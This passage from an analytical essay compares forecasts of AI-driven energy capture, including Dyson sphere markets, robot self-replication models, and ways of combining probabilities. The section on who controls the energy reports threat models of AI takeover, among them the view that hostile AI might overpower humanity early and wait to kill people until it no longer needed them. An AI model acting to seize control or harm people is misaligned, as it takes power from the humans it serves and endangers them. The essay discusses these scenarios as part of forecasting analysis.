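Other Manifold markets listed beside it had quite different probabilities. The table implies a 25% chance before 2100, but two markets for the same date were at 18% and 11%. For 2200, the table gives 41%, while another market was at 55%. In a busy real-money market, traders would buy the cheaper version and sell the more expensive one until the prices met, but here only about ten people had traded, with play money. An earlier copy, *Before what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, had even fewer traders and 51% on "never". With so few traders, the rise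 from 51% to 59% is not good evidence about Dyson spheres.

The long wait for payment is an even bigger problem. A trader who thinks "never" should be priced at 20% rather than 59% may have to wait until 2200 to be paid, and can profit sooner only if other traders come to agree with her. She could bet the same play money on an election next month, so she has little reason to correct the price, and it can stay wrong for years.

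The market's rules would also make some outcomes hard to count, because three independent space agencies have to confirm the sphere's output. If rogue AI built the sphere after humanity died out, no agencies would be left to confirm it.

### Robots that build robots

Growth models base forecasts on how production would expand, rather than on anyone's intuition about a date. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, divides this expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace those workers in factories that can make more robots and more factories. In the third, nanotechnology uses tiny machines to build things from very small parts.

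The first stage produces a one-time increase in output. Forethought guesses that AI instructions could make individual workers about twice as productive and that better management could make firms three times as productive. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might also double the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these effects increase output roughly tenfold, after which the amount of physical work people can do limits further growth.

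The important number for the second stage is the doubling time of the robots and their factories. Forethought estimates it in two ways, both assuming today's machines and unlimited AI to run them.

1. American manufacturing uses physical capital worth about twice what it produces in a year. If all its output were new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Running day and night under better management might shorten this to a year or less.
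2. A robot that worked around the clock as productively as a very good worker would do $240,000 worth of labour a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so a year or two is more realistic. Saving the cost of human engineers and managers might bring it down to about a year.

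The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because each includes several adjustments that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The essay's own estimate also varies, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix.

The doubling time should then fall as manufacturers gain experience. In most industries, costs halve after production doubles between one and ten times, and for the economy as a whole it takes about three doublings. Forethought assumes that robots would become cheaper in a similar way, and that halving their cost would double their growth rate. It expects the cost to halve after every one to five doublings of the number of robots.

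If the first doubling takes d years and the pace doubles after every k doublings, then even an endless series of doublings takes a finite time:

k × d × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2kd

With a first doubling of one year and k = 3, the total approaches six years. Physical limits would stop the process from speeding up forever, so the table below assumes that no doubling can take less than a week. It also assumes that energy use starts at today's level and grows in proportion to the number of robots.

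| Doublings before the pace doubles | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to 1% of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| Pace never changes | 10 years | 37.5 years |

In the middle case, the first ten doublings take more than five years and the other 27 or 28 take less than a year, so people who accept the model care a lot about the beginning. If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, the times in that row become about 16 and 18 years. Raising the limit from one week to two would add only a few months.

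These times are too short if robots start as a negligible part of industry, as they are today. Forethought calculates that sunlight could power about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots on Earth, a billion times as many as manufacturers have ever made. That is 30 doublings. But those robots would use about 10¹⁶ watts, which is only nine doublings above the world's current energy use. Forecasts of the same event can therefore give very different numbers, depending on whether they are measured in robots or watts.

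Forethought uses biology to estimate the speed limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the laws of physics allow self-copying machines complex enough to have a brain to double that fast. This doesn't show that engineers or AI could design an industrial equivalent, which would have to produce its own computer chips, whereas a fruit fly finds its food ready-made.

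The experience curves also break down when extended far enough. Forethought's most aggressive case extends them over the whole billionfold increase and gets a doubling time of less than a second. No factory could double that fast, so the curve must stop applying at some point, and nobody knows where. The essay also points out that if one essential kind of equipment gets cheaper much more slowly than the rest, and nothing can replace it, it will limit the overall growth rate.

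### Taking a planet apart

Calculations about Dyson spheres usually take the material from Mercury. Solar collectors power mines on the surface, the mines supply material for more collectors, and those power more mines. Armstrong and Sandberg's 2013 paper is the best-known calculation of this kind, and the 20-to-60-year estimate uses an adapted version of its model. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Armstrong and Sandberg combined a procedure for disassembling planets with a probe design from the 1980s, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe.

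Simple arithmetic shows why such calculations give short times. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre. If a collector weighs one kilogram per square metre and turns a third of the light into usable power, generating usable power equal to 1% of the Sun's output would take about 1.3 × 10²¹ kilograms of collectors, less than half a percent of Mercury's mass. Common materials are therefore unlikely to run out, although rare ones might.

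Energy isn't much of an obstacle either. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, which one of these collectors would produce in 50 minutes. If mining, refining and manufacturing took a hundred times as much, the collector would still produce that much energy in less than four days. The timelines in these models come mostly from assumptions about how long it takes to make a collector and put it in place. Armstrong and Sandberg assume five years, but the physics doesn't require that figure or imply a different one.

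The same reasoning limits how fast any energy industry can grow by using its own output to expand. If a system takes time P to produce the energy needed to make another like it, and all of its output goes into making more, its doubling time can't be less than 0.69 × P. If P is one month, the minimum doubling time is three weeks. Real growth would be slower because some energy has to go elsewhere and construction takes time.

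Damon Binder has made a detailed design of this sort for power on Earth after AGI, a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build. Epoch AI reports that he found it could double on the scale of weeks. Binder was also one of two people who suggested that Forethought compare the value of factories with their output, the method that gave a doubling time of about a year. The two results are compatible because the slower one is based on existing factories, including their offices, spare capacity and products that do nothing for growth, while the faster one is based on the minimum a growing power system would need. An AI-run industry would presumably start near the slower rate and move towards the faster one, but neither calculation estimates how quickly.

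### From possible to likely

Cotra has argued that a huge population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve that quickly once it automates AI research, but thinks the argument lacks any estimate of how hard the technologies themselves are. It wants a few researchers to choose one technology, define it precisely, specify the number, speed and capability of the AI workers, and then estimate how long those workers would need. Binder's work is the only public example of such an estimate that Epoch AI could think of.

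The essay cites two successes in response to the objection that the future is too uncertain for this kind of forecasting. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it selected these cases and that the record might look much worse if someone could count the failures. The cases also show the method's limits. Tsiolkovsky's equation was right, but he could not have used it to predict whether the first rocket to reach space would come in 1920 or 1990.

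A harder objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests modelling a weaker AI that people can imagine, such as a billion systems that each match the best human experts. If those systems could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the smarter ones still might, but the calculation would at least show what they would have to do better.

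A growth model estimates how long resource capture would take under ideal conditions. To turn that into a probability, a forecaster also has to estimate the chances that suitable AI exists by a certain date, that the machines work roughly as designed, that someone wants so much energy, and that nobody prevents them from getting it. Suppose she gives these 60%, 50%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying them gives about 10%. Her forecast of 10% and a model's estimate of six years may therefore rest on the same view of the engineering.

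A crowd's low probability doesn't refute a growth model. The Metaculus forecasters may think that the robots would double slowly or that governments would stop them. Asking the forecasters about each factor separately would show which they believe.

### Who would control the energy

None of the figures so far gives the chance that AI, rather than people, would decide how to use the energy. In the future that Christiano described to Patel as typical, AI systems run companies and even fight wars on behalf of humans, who spend less and less time on either and keep their money in an index fund. AI would direct nearly all of industry in that world, but people would still own it, so anyone writing a forecasting question about "AI-run industry" has to specify whether that counts.

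Kokotajlo thinks control could change hands before the physical economy has changed much. In explaining the 2023 dates, he expected AI to become able first to do 99% of remote tasks, then to overpower humanity, then to do 99% of all tasks, and only later to actually do them. He thought the first three would happen in the same year, perhaps the same month. He reasoned that overpowering people requires an agent that can do difficult original research, but probably not sophisticated robots.

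If he is right, energy use would change far too late to indicate who is in control. But AI systems that could overpower people might still depend on them. AI systems run on chips that wear out and on power stations that need repairs, and today people do that work. Kokotajlo noted that hostile AI systems would plausibly wait to kill people until they no longer needed them. A forecaster can therefore ask when AI could keep itself running with no human help. That requires something like Forethought's second stage, in which factories can collectively reproduce everything they depend on, though a small set of such factories might be enough.

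Forethought expects faster industrial growth to make an AI takeover possible sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure. Slower growth would give people more time to notice that they were losing control, unless Kokotajlo is right that a takeover needs little machinery.

There is no record of AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, so a forecaster can start from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar, and ask how often the stronger party took the weaker party's resources. The rate will be high if she chooses the arrival of colonists with better weapons, and zero if she chooses new machines, which have made some people richer than others but have never taken anything for themselves. She could also choose hired managers, who control far more wealth than they own and sometimes steal it, though courts and shareholders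 usually restrain them.

Epoch AI complains that arguments from biological growth rates are prone to "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering with a different comparison. The same can easily happen here. A forecaster can make the exercise more useful by writing down several reference classes before looking up any rates, and saying how much weight each deserves and why. If she gives the colonists 20% of the weight with a rate of 80%, the managers 50% with a rate of 5%, and the machines 30% with a rate of zero, her starting estimate is 18.5%. The colonists contribute 16 of those 18.5 percentage points, so the next question is whether AI systems would have goals and allegiances of their own, as colonists did.

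## Comparing a timeline with resource-capture forecasts

Christiano gave a 40% chance that an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere would exist by 2040. Manifold traders put 4% on a finished sphere before 2050, and Metaculus forecasters put 0.3% on a swarm being under construction five years after AGI. The highest of these figures is more than a hundred times the lowest, but the forecasters were answering different questions, in different years and under different conditions. An analyst who wants to know how much they really disagree can take these steps in order:

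1. Match the event. Does it happen when AI could build the thing, when somebody begins or when somebody finishes? Does it matter who controls the result?
2. Match the dates on which people made the forecasts.
3. Match the conditions, such as "after AGI" or "if nobody slows development".
4. Put every forecast in the same form.
5. If one forecast covers the wait for AI and another covers the growth that follows, join them.
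6. Check that no outcome is more probable than something it requires.
7. Say which differences remain, and why.

### Possible, begun or finished

Most of the gap between Christiano's forecast and the Manifold traders' disappears when both are about the same event. The market *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?* covers the event he forecast, and its traders also give 40% by 2040, with 49% by 2050. Another Manifold market, *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?*, requires the sphere to have been built, and its traders give 4% by the end of 2049. Changing the event from "could build" to "has built" therefore lowers the probability from 49% to 4%. The match at 40% isn't independent support for Christiano's forecast, because the first market's description quotes his figures, which may have anchored the traders.

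A forecast of when AI will arrive can be added to a forecast of what happens afterward only if both define AI the same way. Christiano allowed about two years between AI that does human jobs and AI that could build a Dyson sphere. But he told Patel that the gap would be more like weeks or months if it started only when AI could do literally all human cognitive work. An analyst who added his two years to a forecast of that later milestone would count most of the two years twice.

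The opposite mistake is to leave out time that should be counted. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who estimates how long a technology would take after AI should state what AI they assume. One of its examples is AI that can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the estimate assumes a billion such workers but the timeline gives the date of the first one, combining them leaves out the time needed to make nearly a billion more chips.

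### Forecasts from different years

Christiano's interview came out in October 2023, but he thought his 40% probably dated from around the release of ChatGPT or before it. The Metaculus question about a swarm, written by will_aldred, stood at 1% in December 2024, when 37 people had answered, and at 0.3% in November 2025, when 46 had. Someone who quotes the older figure gives a probability more than three times the later one.

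The date a forecast was made matters even more when an analyst subtracts one forecast from another. In November 2023, Kokotajlo's medians were about 2027 for AI that could do nearly all remote jobs and 2031 for a thousandfold rise in energy use, a gap of four years. When Luisa Rodriguez later interviewed him, his median for AI was 2029. Subtracting 2029 from 2031 gives a gap of two years, but this compares a newer AI forecast with an old energy forecast, so it isn't evidence that he now expected industry to grow twice as fast.

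An analyst can partly update an old forecast by removing the probability it assigned to time that has since passed without the event. If Christiano assigned 3 of his 15 percentage points for 2030 to the period before 2027, his probability of a capable AI by 2030, given none by January 2027, is 12/97, or about 12%. His probability by 2040 becomes 37/97, or about 38%. The correction is small because he expected little to happen before 2027. It doesn't account for what he has learned since 2023, which probably matters much more, so only a new forecast from him would fully fix the mismatch in dates.

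### What "after AGI" leaves out

The Metaculus swarm forecast is conditional on AGI arriving and on AGI not causing human extinction. The second condition comes from the series that includes the forecast, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), whose 33 questions assume it unless a question states otherwise.

That condition removes the futures in which a hostile AI expands industry without people. Suppose an analyst accepts the 0.3%, thinks AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and thinks AI would have begun a swarm within five years in 30% of those futures. Her overall chance of a swarm being under construction five years after AGI is

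0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.3%

Nearly all of this comes from futures that the Metaculus forecasters had to ignore. The 10% and 30% are invented, and the correction would be much smaller for someone who thinks a hostile AI would take decades to begin. Still, anyone worried about AI taking resources from people cannot use the 0.3% without correcting it.

### One form for every forecast

Medians are a poor basis for comparing these forecasts, because several don't give one. Christiano gave 40% by 2040 and no later figure. The Manifold traders give a 41% chance of a sphere before 2200, so their median is after 2200 or doesn't exist. Probabilities by a fixed year work better, since even a forecaster who thinks the event will probably never happen can give one for any year.

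A forecast in years then has to be converted into probabilities. Metaculus' *When will humanity use more than one millionth of the sun's energy* (2020) collected answers from 63 people. Their combined forecast had a 25th percentile of 2103, a median of 2314 and a 75th percentile of 4319, and gave an 18% probability to dates after the year 10000. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 20 million times today's energy use, or roughly 24 doublings.

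| Forecast | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI could build a sphere | None | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| Manifold, capability | AI could build a sphere | None | 8% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 49% by 2050 |
| Manifold, construction | Sphere collects 1% of the Sun's output | None | 4% before 2050, 25% before 2100, 41% before 2200 |
| Metaculus, swarm | Construction has begun | AGI five years earlier, no extinction | 0.3% |
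| Metaculus, energy | Use is above about 570 times today's | AGI five years earlier, no extinction | 0.4% |
| Metaculus, millionth | Use is above a millionth of the Sun's output | None | 25% by 2103, 50% by 2314 |

Some forecasts can't go in such a table. People often describe AI's effects in terms of gross domestic product (GDP), but Epoch AI doubts that even a hundredfold rise in GDP would show whether people had spread to the stars. It adds that real GDP growth could fall during full automation, even while output grew explosively in every intuitive sense. An analyst who converts a GDP forecast into watts is making a new forecast and should present it as her own.

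### Joining two waits

The example forecaster's 10%, 50% and 90% values for the arrival of AGI are 3, 12 and 48 years from January 2027. Suppose an interviewer also asks her for the average doubling time of energy use over the ten doublings that would raise it a thousandfold after AGI arrives. She gives 0.4, 1 and 2.5 years at the same percentiles, so the growth takes 4, 10 or 25 years. When will the thousandfold rise be complete?

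The quickest method is to add the matching percentiles of the two stages, but this is right only if the stages move together, so that an early AGI always brings equally fast growth. The sums are 3 + 4 = 7, 12 + 10 = 22 and 48 + 25 = 73 years. A total of 7 years usually requires both stages to go about as quickly as her 10% answers. If the two speeds are independent, the chance of that is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Other combinations can also add up to 7 years or less, such as AGI after 2 years and growth in 5. With lognormal curves for both waits, these raise the chance to about 2%, still far below the 10% that the sum implies.

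If the stages are independent, the analyst has to consider every pairing. A rough way is to give her low, middle and high answers weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, then multiply the weights for each pair:

| | AGI after 3 years (30%) | AGI after 12 years (40%) | AGI after 48 years (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth takes 4 years (30%) | 7 years: 9% | 16 years: 12% | 52 years: 9% |
| Growth takes 10 years (40%) | 13 years: 12% | 22 years: 16% | 58 years: 12% |
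| Growth takes 25 years (30%) | 28 years: 9% | 37 years: 12% | 73 years: 9% |

From shortest to longest, the totals are 7, 13, 16, 22, 28, 37, 52, 58 and 73 years. Their cumulative weights are 9%, 21%, 33%, 49%, 58%, 70%, 79%, 91% and 100%. The cumulative weight passes 10% at 13 years, 50% at 28 and 90% at 58.

These numbers are very coarse. The running sum reaches 49% at 22 years, one percentage point short of half, so the median jumps to 28 years. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) describes another common set of weights, 25%, 50% and 25%, and notes that companies tend to commit to one set or the other. With the second set, the median here is 22 years, although the forecaster's judgments haven't changed.

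Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011), in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean*, trace the 30/40/30 weights to a 1972 memo by Roy Swanson of Exxon, who wanted a quick estimate of the average size of oil reserves. For her AGI wait, the weights give a mean of 20.1 years, fairly close to the lognormal curve's 21.5. But the weights significantly underestimate how widely a lognormal quantity varies. Bickel and colleagues also warn that it may not be justified to combine several three-point inputs and then read off the chance of exceeding a particular value, as one does when taking percentiles from the nine totals.

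A better method takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet draws a random wait from each of the two lognormal curves, adds the two waits, repeats this 10,000 times and sorts the totals.

| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding like percentiles | 7 years | 22 years | 73 years |
| Nine combinations, weights 30/40/30 | 13 years | 28 years | 58 years |
| Nine combinations, weights 25/50/25 | 13 years | 22 years | 58 years |
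| Lognormal curves, independent stages | 11 years | 26 years | 63 years |

All four rows assume that AGI and the thousandfold rise are certain to happen. If she gives AGI a 15% chance of never arriving, and the rise a 30% chance of never following it, her overall probability of the rise can't exceed 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%. Her median is then the wait at which the joined curve reaches 0.50 / 0.595, or 84%. On the lognormal curves, her median moves from 26 years to just over 50. Allowing for "never" can therefore change the median more than the choice of method does.

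### Do early AI and fast growth go together?

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives separate forecasts for when AGI will arrive and for the gap between AGI and an AI that could, with its own labs and factories, produce a century's worth of technology in a year. AI that improves itself is one of its reasons why AGI might come early and also why the gap might be short. Its reasons why AGI might come late are that computing power runs short or today's methods have some basic limit, while its reasons why the gap might be long are that new technology takes tinkering by many people and spreads slowly. If self-improvement matters most, early AGI is likely to be followed by a short gap.

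But there are reasons to expect slower growth at first if AGI arrives early. In 2030 there will be few robots and little spare electricity, so the first doublings could be slow, whereas by 2075 robots may already be cheap and common. A sudden early arrival might also alarm governments into restricting new factories.

In the extreme case, the earlier AGI arrived, the slower the growth that followed would be. Her pairs would then be 3 + 25, 12 + 10 and 48 + 4 years, and no total would be shorter than 22 years. That seems unlikely, because whatever made AGI easy would probably also help AI to design robots and factories. The lengths of the two stages are probably somewhat positively correlated, which would put her 10% year 7 to 11 years away and her 90% year 63 to 73 years away.

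The interviewer can ask the forecaster how long the ten doublings would take if AGI arrived in 2030, and how long if it arrived in 2075. If the forecaster gives the same three numbers both times, the analyst can treat the stages as independent for that forecaster. If the median is 5 years in the first case and 15 in the second, the spreadsheet should use a different growth curve for each AGI date.

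### Multiplying chances for one date

Another way to join stages is to fix a date and multiply probabilities. Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within another three years. A commenter there multiplied the two and got a 1/16 chance, about 6%, that AI would replace half of knowledge workers by 2030.

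The product leaves out other ways to meet the 2030 deadline, such as AGI in 2028 followed by two years of rapid adoption. Including them raises the chance to about 8%, assuming the stages are independent and drawing straight lines between the published percentiles. The second 25% should also be the chance of rapid adoption given that AGI came by 2027, which may be higher than the overall chance. If the earliest AGI always spread fastest, the chance of meeting the deadline would be 25%.

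Such errors grow with more stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities between 16% and 95%, for steps that included cheap robots, enough chips and power, and avoiding war. The product was a 0.4% chance that AI would do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer, and that theirs would be unfair if they had ignored parallel routes to the goal or failed to condition each probability on the success of earlier steps.

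An invented example shows how much the second mistake can matter. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. The average chance per step is 57.5%, and multiplying that average across ten steps gives 0.4%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about half of 0.9¹⁰, or 17%, because every step's chance of success depends on whether progress is easy or hard.

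Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that they avoided both mistakes. They raised their estimates for chip production on the assumption that AI was on track, and lowered those for avoiding war and regulation. It is hard to tell from the list whether they raised their estimates for the technical steps enough. A reader can check by assuming that the first few steps have succeeded, then estimating the next one afresh.

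### No outcome is likelier than what it requires

If outcome B can't happen without A, then by any date B can be no more probable than A:

P(B by year t) ≤ P(A by year t)

If B requires A, B's 10% year can't come before A's, and the same is true of the 50% and 90% years. This comparison works only if both forecasts have the same conditions. A swarm doesn't require high energy use, because it can be under construction while energy use is still low. The Metaculus probability of a swarm therefore doesn't have to be below its probability of a large rise in energy use.

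Christiano's forecast is consistent with the Manifold market's. He gives a 40% chance that an AI able to build a Dyson sphere will exist by 2040, and the market gives a 4% chance that a sphere will be finished by then. If only such an AI could get a sphere built by 2040, a finished sphere can't be more likely than the AI. It could be much less likely, because the AI might take decades to build one, or nobody might want one.

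The longer-range forecasts come closer to contradicting each other. Manifold gives a 25% chance of collecting 1% of the Sun's output before 2100, and Metaculus gives a 25% chance of collecting a millionth of it by 2103. The first amount is 10,000 times the second, so both forecasts can be right only if practically every future that reaches a millionth by then also completes 13 more doublings. Before 2200, Manifold gives 41% for the larger amount, while a straight line between the Metaculus percentiles gives about 37% for the smaller one. These are inconsistent, because the larger amount can't be more likely than the smaller one by the same date.

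The forecasts may differ partly because they cover different events, since the Manifold market counts spheres built by rogue AI and the Metaculus question is about spheres built by humanity. But other Manifold markets give a sphere before 2100 only 11% or 18%, so random error in a tiny market is enough to explain the gap of four percentage points.

Christiano's 40% and the 0.3% from Metaculus also pass the test, because one covers capability by 2040 and the other covers construction within five years of AGI. But this doesn't mean the forecasters agree. Suppose AI could build a sphere within five years of AGI in 80% of futures, as Christiano's two-year gap suggests. For the 0.3% to be right, somebody would have to start building in only about one in 270 of those futures. More likely, the Metaculus forecasters doubt that AI could build one so soon, or they count the five years from a much weaker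 AI than Christiano had in mind. Their median for energy use, only 2.4 times today's, also suggests they expect slow growth.

### Which stage causes the disagreement

Once two forecasts cover the same stages, replacing one stage at a time shows where the forecasters differ. The example forecaster's medians are 12 years for AGI and 10 for growth. Kokotajlo's in 2023 were about 4 years for AI that could do remote work and 4 more for the thousandfold rise. Her total is 22 years and his is 8, a gap of 14. Replacing her AGI median with his lowers her total by 8 years, and replacing her growth median with his lowers it by the other 6. Medians don't add exactly, so this split is approximate, but both stages account for much of the gap.

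Erdil's 2023 forecast had a median of 40 years for remote work and more than 150 years for the energy rise. Adding the example's 10 years to the first median gives only 50, so he and the example forecaster would disagree mainly about what happens after AI arrives, including whether the rise happens at all.

She also disagrees with the Metaculus forecasters about growth. Her answers imply about a 17% chance that the ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold rise, take no more than five years. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecasters gave a 0.4% chance that energy use would exceed 570 times today's level within five years of AGI, and a thousandfold rise must be less likely still. Her figure is more than 40 times theirs. Rewording the AGI question won't close this gap, so she and they should compare estimates of how quickly robots could build more robots.

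### A date is not a growth rate

In his online exchange with Kokotajlo, Vasco Grilo started from Kokotajlo's 2031 median for the thousandfold rise in energy use. He assumed that energy use would grow by the same percentage every year from 2023. He therefore inferred that Kokotajlo expected it to rise by a factor of 1000^(4/8), or 31.6, by 2027, halfway through the eight years.

Kokotajlo replied that he did not expect that, and that his median for energy use in 2027 was probably the same as Grilo's. He expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year of that, and a self-copying robot economy within about three more years, with almost all of the growth coming at the end.

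The table compares Grilo's path with an invented one of the kind Kokotajlo described. In the invented path, ordinary energy use grows by 2% a year. A robot industry starts in January 2029, using a thousandth of the world's energy, and its energy use then doubles about every 1.8 months.

| End of year | Steady growth | Late growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 32 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 75 | 1.1 |
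| 2029 | 178 | 1.2 |
| 2030 | 422 | 11 |
| 2031 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The paths start and end at the same values but differ almost everywhere in between. Distinguishing the second path from ordinary growth before 2030 would require measuring how quickly the robot industry itself doubles.

Uncertainty about the date makes the median path even more abrupt. If each possible future looks like the right-hand column but takes off in a different year, then in 2030 slightly more than half of the futures have not yet passed a thousandfold rise, and most of those are still near today's level. The median forecast for energy use therefore stays low until shortly before the median date, then rises sharply. The average can be far higher than the median. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance of a thousandfold rise by 2027, and expects no change otherwise, has an average forecast of about 51 times today's use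 and a median forecast of no change.

Drawing a straight line between two points on a cumulative probability curve is much safer than drawing one between energy-use forecasts for two dates. The forecaster has already limited how far the probability can rise between the two points, but she has set no such limit on energy use between the dates.

### A checklist for published comparisons

- Does the comparison give the wording of each question, and say whether the event is possible, begun or finished?
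- If control matters, does each forecast cover it, or only the amount of energy?
- Does it give the date of each forecast, rather than the date of the article that quoted it?
- Does it state every condition, including any that rules out extinction or a deliberate slowdown?
- Does a wait "after AGI" start from the same AI that the timeline dates, with no missing or repeated stage?
- Does it compare probabilities for the same year, with "never" included in all of them?
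- If it joins stages, does it say whether they move together, and show how the answer changes if they don't?
- If it multiplies probabilities, does each one assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and does the total include other routes?
- Is any outcome more probable than something it needs?
- Does it attribute a growth path to a forecaster who gave only a date?
- Does it say which stage causes the remaining disagreement, and would the gap survive a small change in the curves, the weights or the number of traders?
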